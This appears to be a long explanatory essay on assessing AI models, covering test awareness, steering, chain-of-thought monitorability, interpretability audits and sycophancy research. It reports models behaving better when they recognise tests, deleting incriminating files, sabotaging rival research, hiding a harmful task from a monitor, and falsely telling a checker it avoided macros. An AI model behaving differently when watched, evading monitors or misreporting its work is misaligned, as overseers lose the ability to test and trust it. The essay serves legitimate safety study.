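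A model's behaviour can change abruptly from one version to the next. In one of Anthropic's tests, which gave models an opportunity to sabotage a rival AI's research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in over 40 per cent of trials. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did. A prediction based on the old model would have been far too pessimistic in this case. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also mentioned in every trial that it might be in a test.

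### A model that recognises the test

A car can't recognise a test unless somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. Nobody programmed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for tests, but in one conversation it told a simulated user that it thought the user was testing it. The user had kept stating strong political opinions and then abandoning them as soon as the model disagreed, and the model said that people don't change their minds like that.

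Anthropic found remarks or refusals of this kind in about 13 per cent of transcripts from its automated audits, in which another model invents a situation and plays the other parts. Two outside organisations noticed the same change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model mentioned a test unprompted in 16.6 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found clear references to a test in 58 per cent of its cases, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1.

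These percentages measure how often the model mentioned a test, which may differ from how often it could recognise one. When AISI asked models directly whether a situation was a test or real use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors, so older models may have recognised many tests without saying so.

Recognition matters because models rarely misbehave when they say they are in a test. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and never does harm in those, but does harm in 5 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. Its score on the test will be:

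(0.8 × 0%) + (0.2 × 5%) = 1%

The test would understate the real rate by a factor of five. An assessor could exclude the trials in which the model mentions a test, but that works only if the model says so whenever it recognises one. The remaining trials might also involve different temptations from those in the trials it recognised as tests.

### Suppressing the recognition

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers compared the finished model's activations with those of a version from earlier in training. Some of the features that had strengthened most on misconduct tests responded to fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-written text. The researchers then used steering to weaken these features and others that seemed related to recognising a test. They also weakened vectors made by subtracting the activations for one statement from those for its opposite, such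 as "fictional scenario" and "real scenario". They tried 14 directions in all, one at a time.

| Test | Trials in which the model normally mentioned a test | Normal rate of misconduct | Highest rate after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented workplace temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Chances to commit financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

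In one of the workplace scenarios, the model had access to files showing that it had broken a company's rules, and it could delete them during a maintenance period without leaving a record. Normally it refused to delete them, and it didn't mention a test. When the researchers weakened an internal direction that distinguished tests from ordinary conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

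Weakening ten randomly chosen features by the same amount produced no misconduct on the workplace test, so the effect wasn't just due to disrupting the model. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 8–9 per cent is the highest result from 14 attempts, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to get the largest effect they could without making the output incoherent. Most of the other directions produced between 0 and 5 per cent. But no one knows how much of the recognition the steering removed, so the model might behave worse with none left.

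Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers. After steering suppressed its recognition of tests, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions instead of pursuing its own aims, and even the worst result was below Claude Sonnet 4's normal rate of about 11 per cent. Recognising a test may simply remind the model of ethical rules. The steering might also have made the model reason less carefully. The best evidence that the improvement was partly real comes from the test on financial crimes, where the model behaved well even though it seldom mentioned being tested.

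The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives this experiment as its first example of influential work. A researcher with only black-box access could have counted the model's remarks about tests, but couldn't have suppressed its recognition of tests to see what changed.

### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure unspoken recognition of tests. Its researchers removed audits that openly mentioned testing, then used a tool to describe the model's activations in words. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test. In the remaining audits, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed recognition, usually without any mention of it in the text. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous, and 83 per cent showed none. Of about 2,700 turns from real programming work by the company's staff, seven (roughly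 0.3 per cent) showed recognition.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the range as 8 to 17 per cent, which matches the count with and without the ambiguous turns, but wrongly attributes it to a linear probe. The probe was a separate method, which Anthropic found noisy and only weakly related to the descriptions. The range is also a share of turns, not conversations. When the researchers counted conversations, nearly 29 per cent contained at least one turn with unspoken recognition.

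The researchers also repeated the suppression experiment on an early version of the model. Misconduct rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Scores for deceiving users rose slightly, but no conversation scored more than 4 out of 10. The model still behaved better than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Astral Codex Ten objects that suppression might have removed 1 per cent of the recognition or all of it, so nobody can treat the new rate of misconduct as the true one.

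Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did the most thorough check of this kind of measurement, using natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing recognition if the description of any one token referred to a test. Anthropic reports recognition in 16 per cent of cases on a test of whether the model would destroy files while programming, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on the company's website.

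False alarms are a serious concern because a response counts as showing recognition if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description had a 0.35 per cent chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 16 per cent of responses would contain at least one error. The low figure for real conversations suggests that errors are rarer than that, at least on ordinary text. Real programming sessions give a less exact comparison, since two out of 50 showed recognition, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.5 to 14 per cent. Both of those sessions were about designing tests.

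Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure changed when it should. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered the model away. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts for 11 tests to make them more realistic. A chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

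These results make the measure useful for comparing tests, but the true share of programming problems on which the model recognises a test may not be 26 per cent. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure detected recognition less often than the model openly stated it, because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the passage containing that statement.

### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

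Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and an assessor can read it without examining the model's internal mechanisms. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without making a second model suspicious. It succeeded in 1.5 per cent of attempts when the second model could read its reasoning, and in 43 per cent when the reasoning was hidden.

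Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring models' written reasoning but warned that this might be fragile. The evidence was still encouraging in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had trouble shaping their written reasoning as instructed, which would make it hard for them to hide anything in it.

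By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could weaken monitoring: solving problems without writing out any steps, and controlling what the model writes. Models that predicted text better before further training were better at solving problems without written steps, and some design changes also improved this ability. Further training by trial and reward could increase a model's control over what it writes, as could training on text written by other models. Neither ability directly measures how much a monitor would miss, but the researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more capable.

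The tenants' chatbot shows why ability alone could have this effect. A weaker model may need to write "the tenancy began in 2019, so the older rules apply" before it can give the right advice, and a lawyer can check that line. A stronger model might work this out within its layers and write only the advice. The lawyer would then have less reasoning to check, even though the model wouldn't be hiding anything.

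Others have reported the same trend. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models AISI tests before release. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers saw less visible reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One possible reason is that this model reportedly runs its activations through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it do more computation before writing anything (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer at the same time. If so, assessors will find that harder to confirm.

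A model's written reasoning can also leave out information an assessor needs. During training, researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview to do a task without macros, which are small built-in programs. It used them anyway and added a line to its script saying that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a checker, but nothing in its written output did. Anthropic didn't test whether those activations caused the false statement.

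Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline in how useful models' written reasoning is to monitors. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its answer. They tried it on three models that had shown this decline, and it helped in every case. But reasoning can predict an answer without describing how the model reached it.

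### Watching real use and disguising tests

People who favour studying AI from the outside can reply that test awareness is a problem with artificial tests. Assessors who watch real use don't have to disguise a test. The low rates of recognition in real conversations support this, and Anthropic also compared its tests with real work. While its staff used early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for programming, another model checked about a tenth of the actions. It found a few careless ones, such as choosing weaker security settings than the user wanted, but no attempts to hide them and no more problems than with earlier models.

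Real use rarely produces the situations that worry assessors most. If one conversation in 100,000 gives a model a real chance to cover up its own misconduct, then 10 million conversations contain only about 100 such chances. Even if the model behaves well in all of them, by the rule of three its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations could be as high as 3 per cent. Testers invent blackmail scenarios because waiting for real ones would take too long and might hurt someone. Tests don't remove that danger entirely, since some recent security incidents involving AI agents began during testing.

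Assessors can also make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic filtered out some of the least plausible audit scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose test-awareness scores were about 25 per cent higher without the filter. Astral Codex Ten considers less obvious tests the definitive solution. *AI safety at the frontier*, a research roundup, reports that replaying real conversations and simulating real deployments measure misconduct more accurately. The charity could replay last month's messages through a new version of the model before tenants use it.

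Disguising a test may not work for long. According to the same roundup, models score as safer on benchmarks after training on text that describes how researchers design their tests. Researchers who publish a test so that others can check it may therefore help the next model recognise it. An assessor who sees only a model's answers also can't tell whether the disguise worked, because the model may have recognised the test even if its answers don't mention one.

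## How far can findings about internals be trusted?

An assessor who can't rely on a model's answers can examine its activations, but researchers have often misread those too. Some critics think the most ambitious kind of interpretability, which traces behaviour to particular neurons and circuits, was never likely to work. Other researchers have since used internal evidence to explain real faults in models before their release. How much trust a finding deserves depends largely on what the assessor knew before examining the model's internals.

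### Are models too complex to explain?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that neurons are the wrong level for studying a large model. When a system has a huge number of weakly connected parts, scientists usually learn more from patterns in the whole. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast rain by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

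They also argue that any explanation short enough to read must leave things out, and that it will tend to leave out unusual cases, where failures often do the most harm. A leading model's parameters fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller.

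This is a convincing argument against trying to explain a whole model. Narrow questions need much shorter explanations, such as Arora and colleagues' small circuit for verbs, but the point about unusual cases still applies to them. If the question is whether the tenants' chatbot uses the date of the tenancy, the explanation "The model reads the start date and applies the right rules" might be true of nearly every message but false for a tenant who renewed her agreement in the year the law changed.

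Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that research on internals has a poor track record, with returns that have been "roughly nonexistent". They cite a test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT shared a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the neurons involved in one task in the model Chinchilla, but those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance when the task's format changed slightly.

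They wrote this in May 2025, before most of the evidence in interpretability's favour appeared. They also complained that neurons often respond to unrelated things, which Cammarata now disputes. He says researchers can understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis, and his employer sells interpretability tools.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop that reads and changes patterns of activity spread across many neurons. They say it has made models more honest and removed dangerous knowledge from them. It requires the same white-box access as circuit tracing and is itself a way to study internal mechanisms. Their essay therefore doesn't support the claim that assessors can ignore what happens inside a model, and it doesn't propose that researchers study society instead.

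### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. A scan covers many small regions, and if analysts test each one without correcting for the number of tests, some will seem to respond by chance.

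*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar mistakes in AI research. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that change activations have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. These networks have learned nothing, so the explanations can't be describing anything they learned. A probe can still succeed on such a network because random arithmetic turns different messages into different activations, which may be all the probe needs to tell the messages apart.

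The number of features in a large model makes accidental matches likely. Suppose a researcher compares 100,000 features between honest and dishonest answers and keeps every difference that chance would produce only once in 1,000 tries. If none of the features has anything to do with honesty, about 100 will still pass:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100

A few of those 100 will probably have labels that mention secrets or guilt, and the researcher can easily build a convincing story around them.

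Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate with a margin of error, and to test it against specific alternatives. The charity's researcher could train the probe for the age of a tenancy again on a copy of the model with random parameters. If the probe does equally well there, its accuracy shows only that the tenants' messages contain the date. Two different explanations can also fit the same observations equally well, and more data may not solve this problem.

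### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into features. It then tested them on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including those that used jailbreaks. The team left some kinds of jailbreak out of the training examples to see how well each detector worked on unfamiliar ones.

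In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared ordinary probes, which read a model's raw activations, with probes that read a small number of a sparse autoencoder's features. They expected the feature-based probes to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the ordinary probes were nearly perfect and needed much less compute, while the feature-based probes did worse. The team then cut back its basic research on autoencoders.

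Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on a wider range of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The autoencoders at first seemed good at exposing poor-quality data and accidental correlations, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers describe how promising results repeatedly misled them until they looked hard for a strong method to compare with. The negative result is more credible because they had hoped the autoencoders would outperform simpler methods. It isn't fully independent confirmation, though, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both studies.

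These results count against autoencoders and in favour of probes, which also read activations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the DeepMind team still recommends autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, which probes can't do. Autoencoders have helped researchers discover, for instance, that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person.

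### Finding a flaw that someone planted

Researchers can test whether internal evidence reveals something an auditor didn't already suspect by training a flaw into a model and asking someone else to find it. Anthropic did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. During training, a program called a reward model often scores a language model's answers, and the language model can learn to exploit faults in the scoring. The researchers made up a University of Oxford study of 52 such faults, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. They trained the model on documents about the study, then taught it to exploit 47 of the faults and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds by working out the motive behind all the odd behaviour.

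In an earlier version of the exercise, AI auditors succeeded using a sparse autoencoder trained on the same material as the model, including the invented documents. They failed when researchers trained the autoencoder without those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly an elaborate way to search the training data, which an outside auditor might not be allowed to see.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that advantage by using general text to train both an autoencoder and their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The auditor was an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and read descriptions of the activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors using the natural language autoencoder found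 the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditors still failed about six times in seven. If each attempt independently has a 13 per cent chance of success, running the audit 20 times gives a 94 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87²⁰). But about 17 of the 20 reports would miss the motive, and an auditor of a real model has no answer key to show which reports are correct.

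Some features of the experiment favoured the new tool. The researchers applied it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model faults. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned individual quirks but never the idea that connected them. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Another Claude model graded the reports. The researchers had extended its instructions to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. They did this because the old instructions undervalued such reports, but the change probably helped the tool's score.

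The tool also did little to help auditors find more of the odd behaviours. It mostly helped them trace behaviour they had already noticed to a cause. When auditors could search the text from the model's first stage of training, they often found the invented Oxford study almost at once, and the descriptions of activations gave no extra benefit. If a company gives auditors access to its training data, a plain text search may be the better tool.

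### Explaining faults before release

A planted flaw may differ from one that arises by accident, so evidence from real assessments is more valuable. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, researchers could confirm the new tool's explanation of the unexpected replies in Russian by finding the faulty training data.

In another case from the same audit, testers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its code-running tool to return 492. The model's instructions were to report results accurately. It answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. Someone reading only the conversation couldn't tell whether the model had overlooked the tool's result or concealed it.

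The descriptions suggested that the model worked out 491 before using the tool and went back to that answer afterwards. Circuit tracing supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than a feature for the tool's 92 did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but not planned to deceive anyone. That part of the explanation is less certain because circuit tracing didn't test it.

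The tool may also miss things that a model can't describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other methods might detect even if no description mentioned it. They also trained models to answer direct questions about activations, which would be more convenient than reading general descriptions. But simple changes to a question's wording moved the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. One of these models gave a confident but invented explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks.

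In the cases with clear results, researchers started with odd behaviour and looked for its cause. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may be able to "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

The success rate from the auditing exercise shows how little. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive. An audit would find such a motive 13 per cent of the time and never reports one that doesn't exist. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive is:

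(0.10 × 0.87) ÷ (0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90) ≈ 0.088

The assessor's estimate falls only from 10 per cent to 8.8 per cent. If the audit had found a motive, the estimate would have risen to 100 per cent, on the generous assumption that the tool never raises a false alarm.

### One correct alarm in a thousand

False alarms are the main difficulty for a company that wants to monitor activations all the time. Probes need little enough compute to run continuously. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model gets a high score by cheating at its task. Goodfire found a clear internal signal of this cheating and says the probes can detect it in real time and at large scale.

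A detector can be very accurate in tests and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Take a detector that catches 99 per cent of bad cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. If one case in 100,000 is bad, 10 million cases give these results:

| | Cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 99 |
| Good | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,098 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 alarms are correct, or about one in 1,000. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need more than 8,300 hours to check them all, or over four years of full-time work.

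The result depends mostly on the false alarm rate. When bad cases are rare and the detector catches nearly all of them, the chance that an alarm is correct is roughly:

share of cases that are bad ÷ false alarm rate = 0.00001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.001

The false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be correct. Improving the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would make almost no difference.

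The detector is still useful as a filter, because it narrows 10 million cases to about 100,000 while missing only one of the 100 bad ones. A second detector with the same error rates could then check the flagged cases. It would flag 98 of the bad ones and about 1,000 of the good ones, so roughly one alarm in 11 would be correct. This works only if the detectors make different mistakes. If crime fiction triggers both, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors. A company could reasonably use the first alarm to trigger a closer look, but banning a user based on that alarm alone would be reckless.

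The same arithmetic applies to a filter that reads a model's outputs. An internal detector's detection rate is harder to measure, because researchers have few confirmed examples of a model secretly scheming and often have to create their own. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector might catch only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", in which case it would score very well on a test but miss strategic deception. The false alarm rate is easier to measure, since harmless conversations are plentiful. By the rule of three, 300,000 of them without an alarm would put the rate below about one in 100,000.

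Because of the base rate, success in an auditing exercise is also weak evidence that a method will work for monitoring. Whoever sets up the exercise has planted a flaw, so there is certainly something to find. An investigator who starts from a known incident similarly knows that something went wrong.

### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what they call pragmatic interpretability. Progress on reverse-engineering, including their own, had disappointed them. Autoencoders still reproduced activations with large errors, and models often compensated when researchers disabled a part, which made experiments hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as how agents work through long tasks.

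The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda and colleagues regret judging autoencoders in 2024 by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations. The researchers couldn't tell from a better score whether the autoencoders had become more useful.

Nanda and colleagues' main example of the new approach is Anthropic's use of steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. A vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked better than autoencoder features, and the researchers needed only a partial understanding of the model. Nanda and colleagues overstate the result when they say that interpretability researchers "were able to fix" a broken evaluation, because it is unclear how much recognition remained.

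Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* criticized the change from two directions. One feared that a demand for results within ten years would discourage deep science, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. A third, apparently Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Nanda and colleagues hadn't asked anyone to abandon the ambitious work, which they describe as one bet among several. Cammarata continued that work and reported more hopeful findings about neurons ten months later.

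Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team said it used to concentrate on breaking networks into understandable components and working out how they interact, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey emphasizes urgent needs more than disappointment. AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions. Lindsey also says written reasoning is becoming less useful to monitors, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps.

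These are good reasons to want better internal tools, but they don't make the existing ones more accurate. Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors that build on it. But the team doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". Amodei had wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, which was less than a month away when Lindsey made this admission.

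### What a label on an internal state means

Even if a tool never raised a false alarm, we would still have to ask what it had detected. For example, a tool might report that the tenants' chatbot believes a tenancy began in 2019. Two philosophers argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) that activations alone can't justify a word like "believes".

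Researchers usually look for beliefs by training a probe to separate true sentences from false ones. One early probe seemed to detect truth, but it didn't work on sentences containing a negation, so it must have learned something narrower. Later studies found patterns that hold up better. But true sentences also tend to sound reasonable or be accepted by experts, and a probe can't distinguish truth from these properties unless the examples include sentences where they differ. The categories researchers choose also affect the results. In experiments on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, researchers got very different results when they described the board in terms of the two players' turns instead of black and white.

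Friedman and Duede are most concerned about the distinction between believing something and accepting it. A barrister can accept a client's story for the purpose of arguing a case without believing it. Both states guide what the barrister says and have to be fairly consistent, so a probe might respond to either in the same way. Philosophers tell them apart by what changes them. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake.

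To apply this test to the chatbot, researchers could ask it to draft a friendly letter to the landlord and then, with the same evidence, a sworn statement for the court. If it treats 2019 as settled in the letter but asks for proof before writing the statement, it had probably only accepted the date for the task. They could also keep the task the same and attach an agreement dated 2023, to see whether the chatbot gives up the earlier date. In both cases, they learn what the internal state is from how the chatbot behaves under different conditions.

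Friedman and Duede want researchers to combine tools for examining a model's internals with behavioural testing in realistic settings. They suspect that perfect access to those internals might be neither necessary nor sufficient to establish whether the model has desires.

Evidence from internals is never entirely independent of behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who turned to internals because behaviour can mislead. Researchers come to trust a label such as "intends to deceive" when it predicts behaviour in cases where they know the truth, for instance in models they have trained to deceive. An assessor who then relies on the label where behaviour looks innocent has to assume that the activations mean the same thing there. Experiments such as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' checks on their measure of test recognition can make that assumption more plausible.

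### Potts's replies to the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford University, answers several common objections. One is that networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. This is a good reason to keep studying networks, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Hendrycks and Hiscott, who would answer that biologists don't start from subatomic particles.

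Potts also rejects the claim that interpretability has never improved a model. Zeiler and Fergus used their study of an image network to build a leading image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for some language models. Potts uses the way models keep track of word order to answer sceptics, who often say that scaling up simple systems beats adding human insight. Enlarging the original method wouldn't have let models handle very long texts, and researchers found better methods by studying what the models had learned.

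He concedes much more on safety. When he wrote, he could cite no convincing success, and he thought most of the gains had come from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. This concession is now somewhat out of date, because Anthropic published its steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the following month, and the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview came after that.

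His practical advice fits the later evidence better. Potts said that if his livelihood and reputation depended on judging the risk of releasing a model, he would rely in the near term on large, varied teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model fail. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects this kind of testing to start failing as models take on higher-stakes work.

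## What did each approach reveal about chatbots that agree too much?

Suppose a tenant tells the housing charity's chatbot that her landlord has no right to keep any of her deposit, and mentions in passing that she burned a hole in the carpet. A good adviser would tell her that the burn weakens her claim, but a sycophantic chatbot might say she is right to be furious. Sycophantic chatbots agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Researchers have studied sycophancy in public use, in laboratory tests, in trials with thousands of people and in models' activations, so it shows what each approach can contribute to the study of one problem.

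### An update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

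OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing the update. The update generally did well on automated tests. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

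The only warning came from experts who talk to each new model before launch. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Public use exposed the problem within three days, which gives some support to studying AI among people. However, the A/B test also involved real users, and it supported the release. It measured whether people liked the answers, which is a poor way to detect flattery. Interpretability plays no part in OpenAI's account. A laboratory test for sycophancy might have caught the problem without it, and the company promised to add one.

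Public reactions were also mixed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9 per cent of user discussions, for example that ChatGPT would endorse harmful thoughts. Some people lost motivation when they realised that their confidence in their work rested on flattery, while others valued the chatbot's support.

### What agreement does to people

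Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the harm in two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

The team first tested the behaviour of 11 models in the laboratory and found that they endorsed users' conduct 49 per cent more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's conduct 39 per cent of the time, and the models averaged 48 points higher, or about 87 per cent. These rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's conduct. That left only 885 of 3,027 replies for a typical model, though the team found the same pattern when it counted the excluded replies in various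 ways.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these, about as often as if they had answered at random. This means the models often disagreed with the forum, but to show that they favour the user, researchers would also need posts in which the forum had cleared the poster.

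The experiments with people are stronger evidence. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Random assignment determined whether the model had instructions to treat their actions as justified or as unjustified. Compared with people who talked to the disapproving version, those who talked to the agreeing version:

- rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right;
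- were 10 per cent less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour;
- rated the answers 9 per cent higher in quality;
- trusted the model's competence 8 per cent more and its integrity 9 per cent more;
- said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. An agreeing reply reduced their willingness to make amends by 28 per cent in one experiment and 21 per cent in the other. Participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an agreeing one. Participants trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it than when they thought an AI had, but it did not influence their judgement any more.

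None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving one. In the live conversations, average willingness to make amends was about 4.4 out of 7 with the agreeing chatbot and 4.9 with the disapproving one. Agreement would account for most of the difference if the average without any conversation were 4.8, but disapproval would if it were 4.5. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral comparison and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Nobody could check who was at fault in the real conflicts either, so some participants may have owed no apology.

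A later study by a team that includes Cheng and Lee did have a neutral chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the agreeing chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people.

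In an experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with an agreeing chatbot didn't lead people to blame the other person in a conflict any more than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. This suggests that disapproval may have caused some of the earlier effect, although people can refuse to apologise without blaming the other side more. The measured harm is therefore modest, and most of the evidence is what people said about their feelings and intentions.

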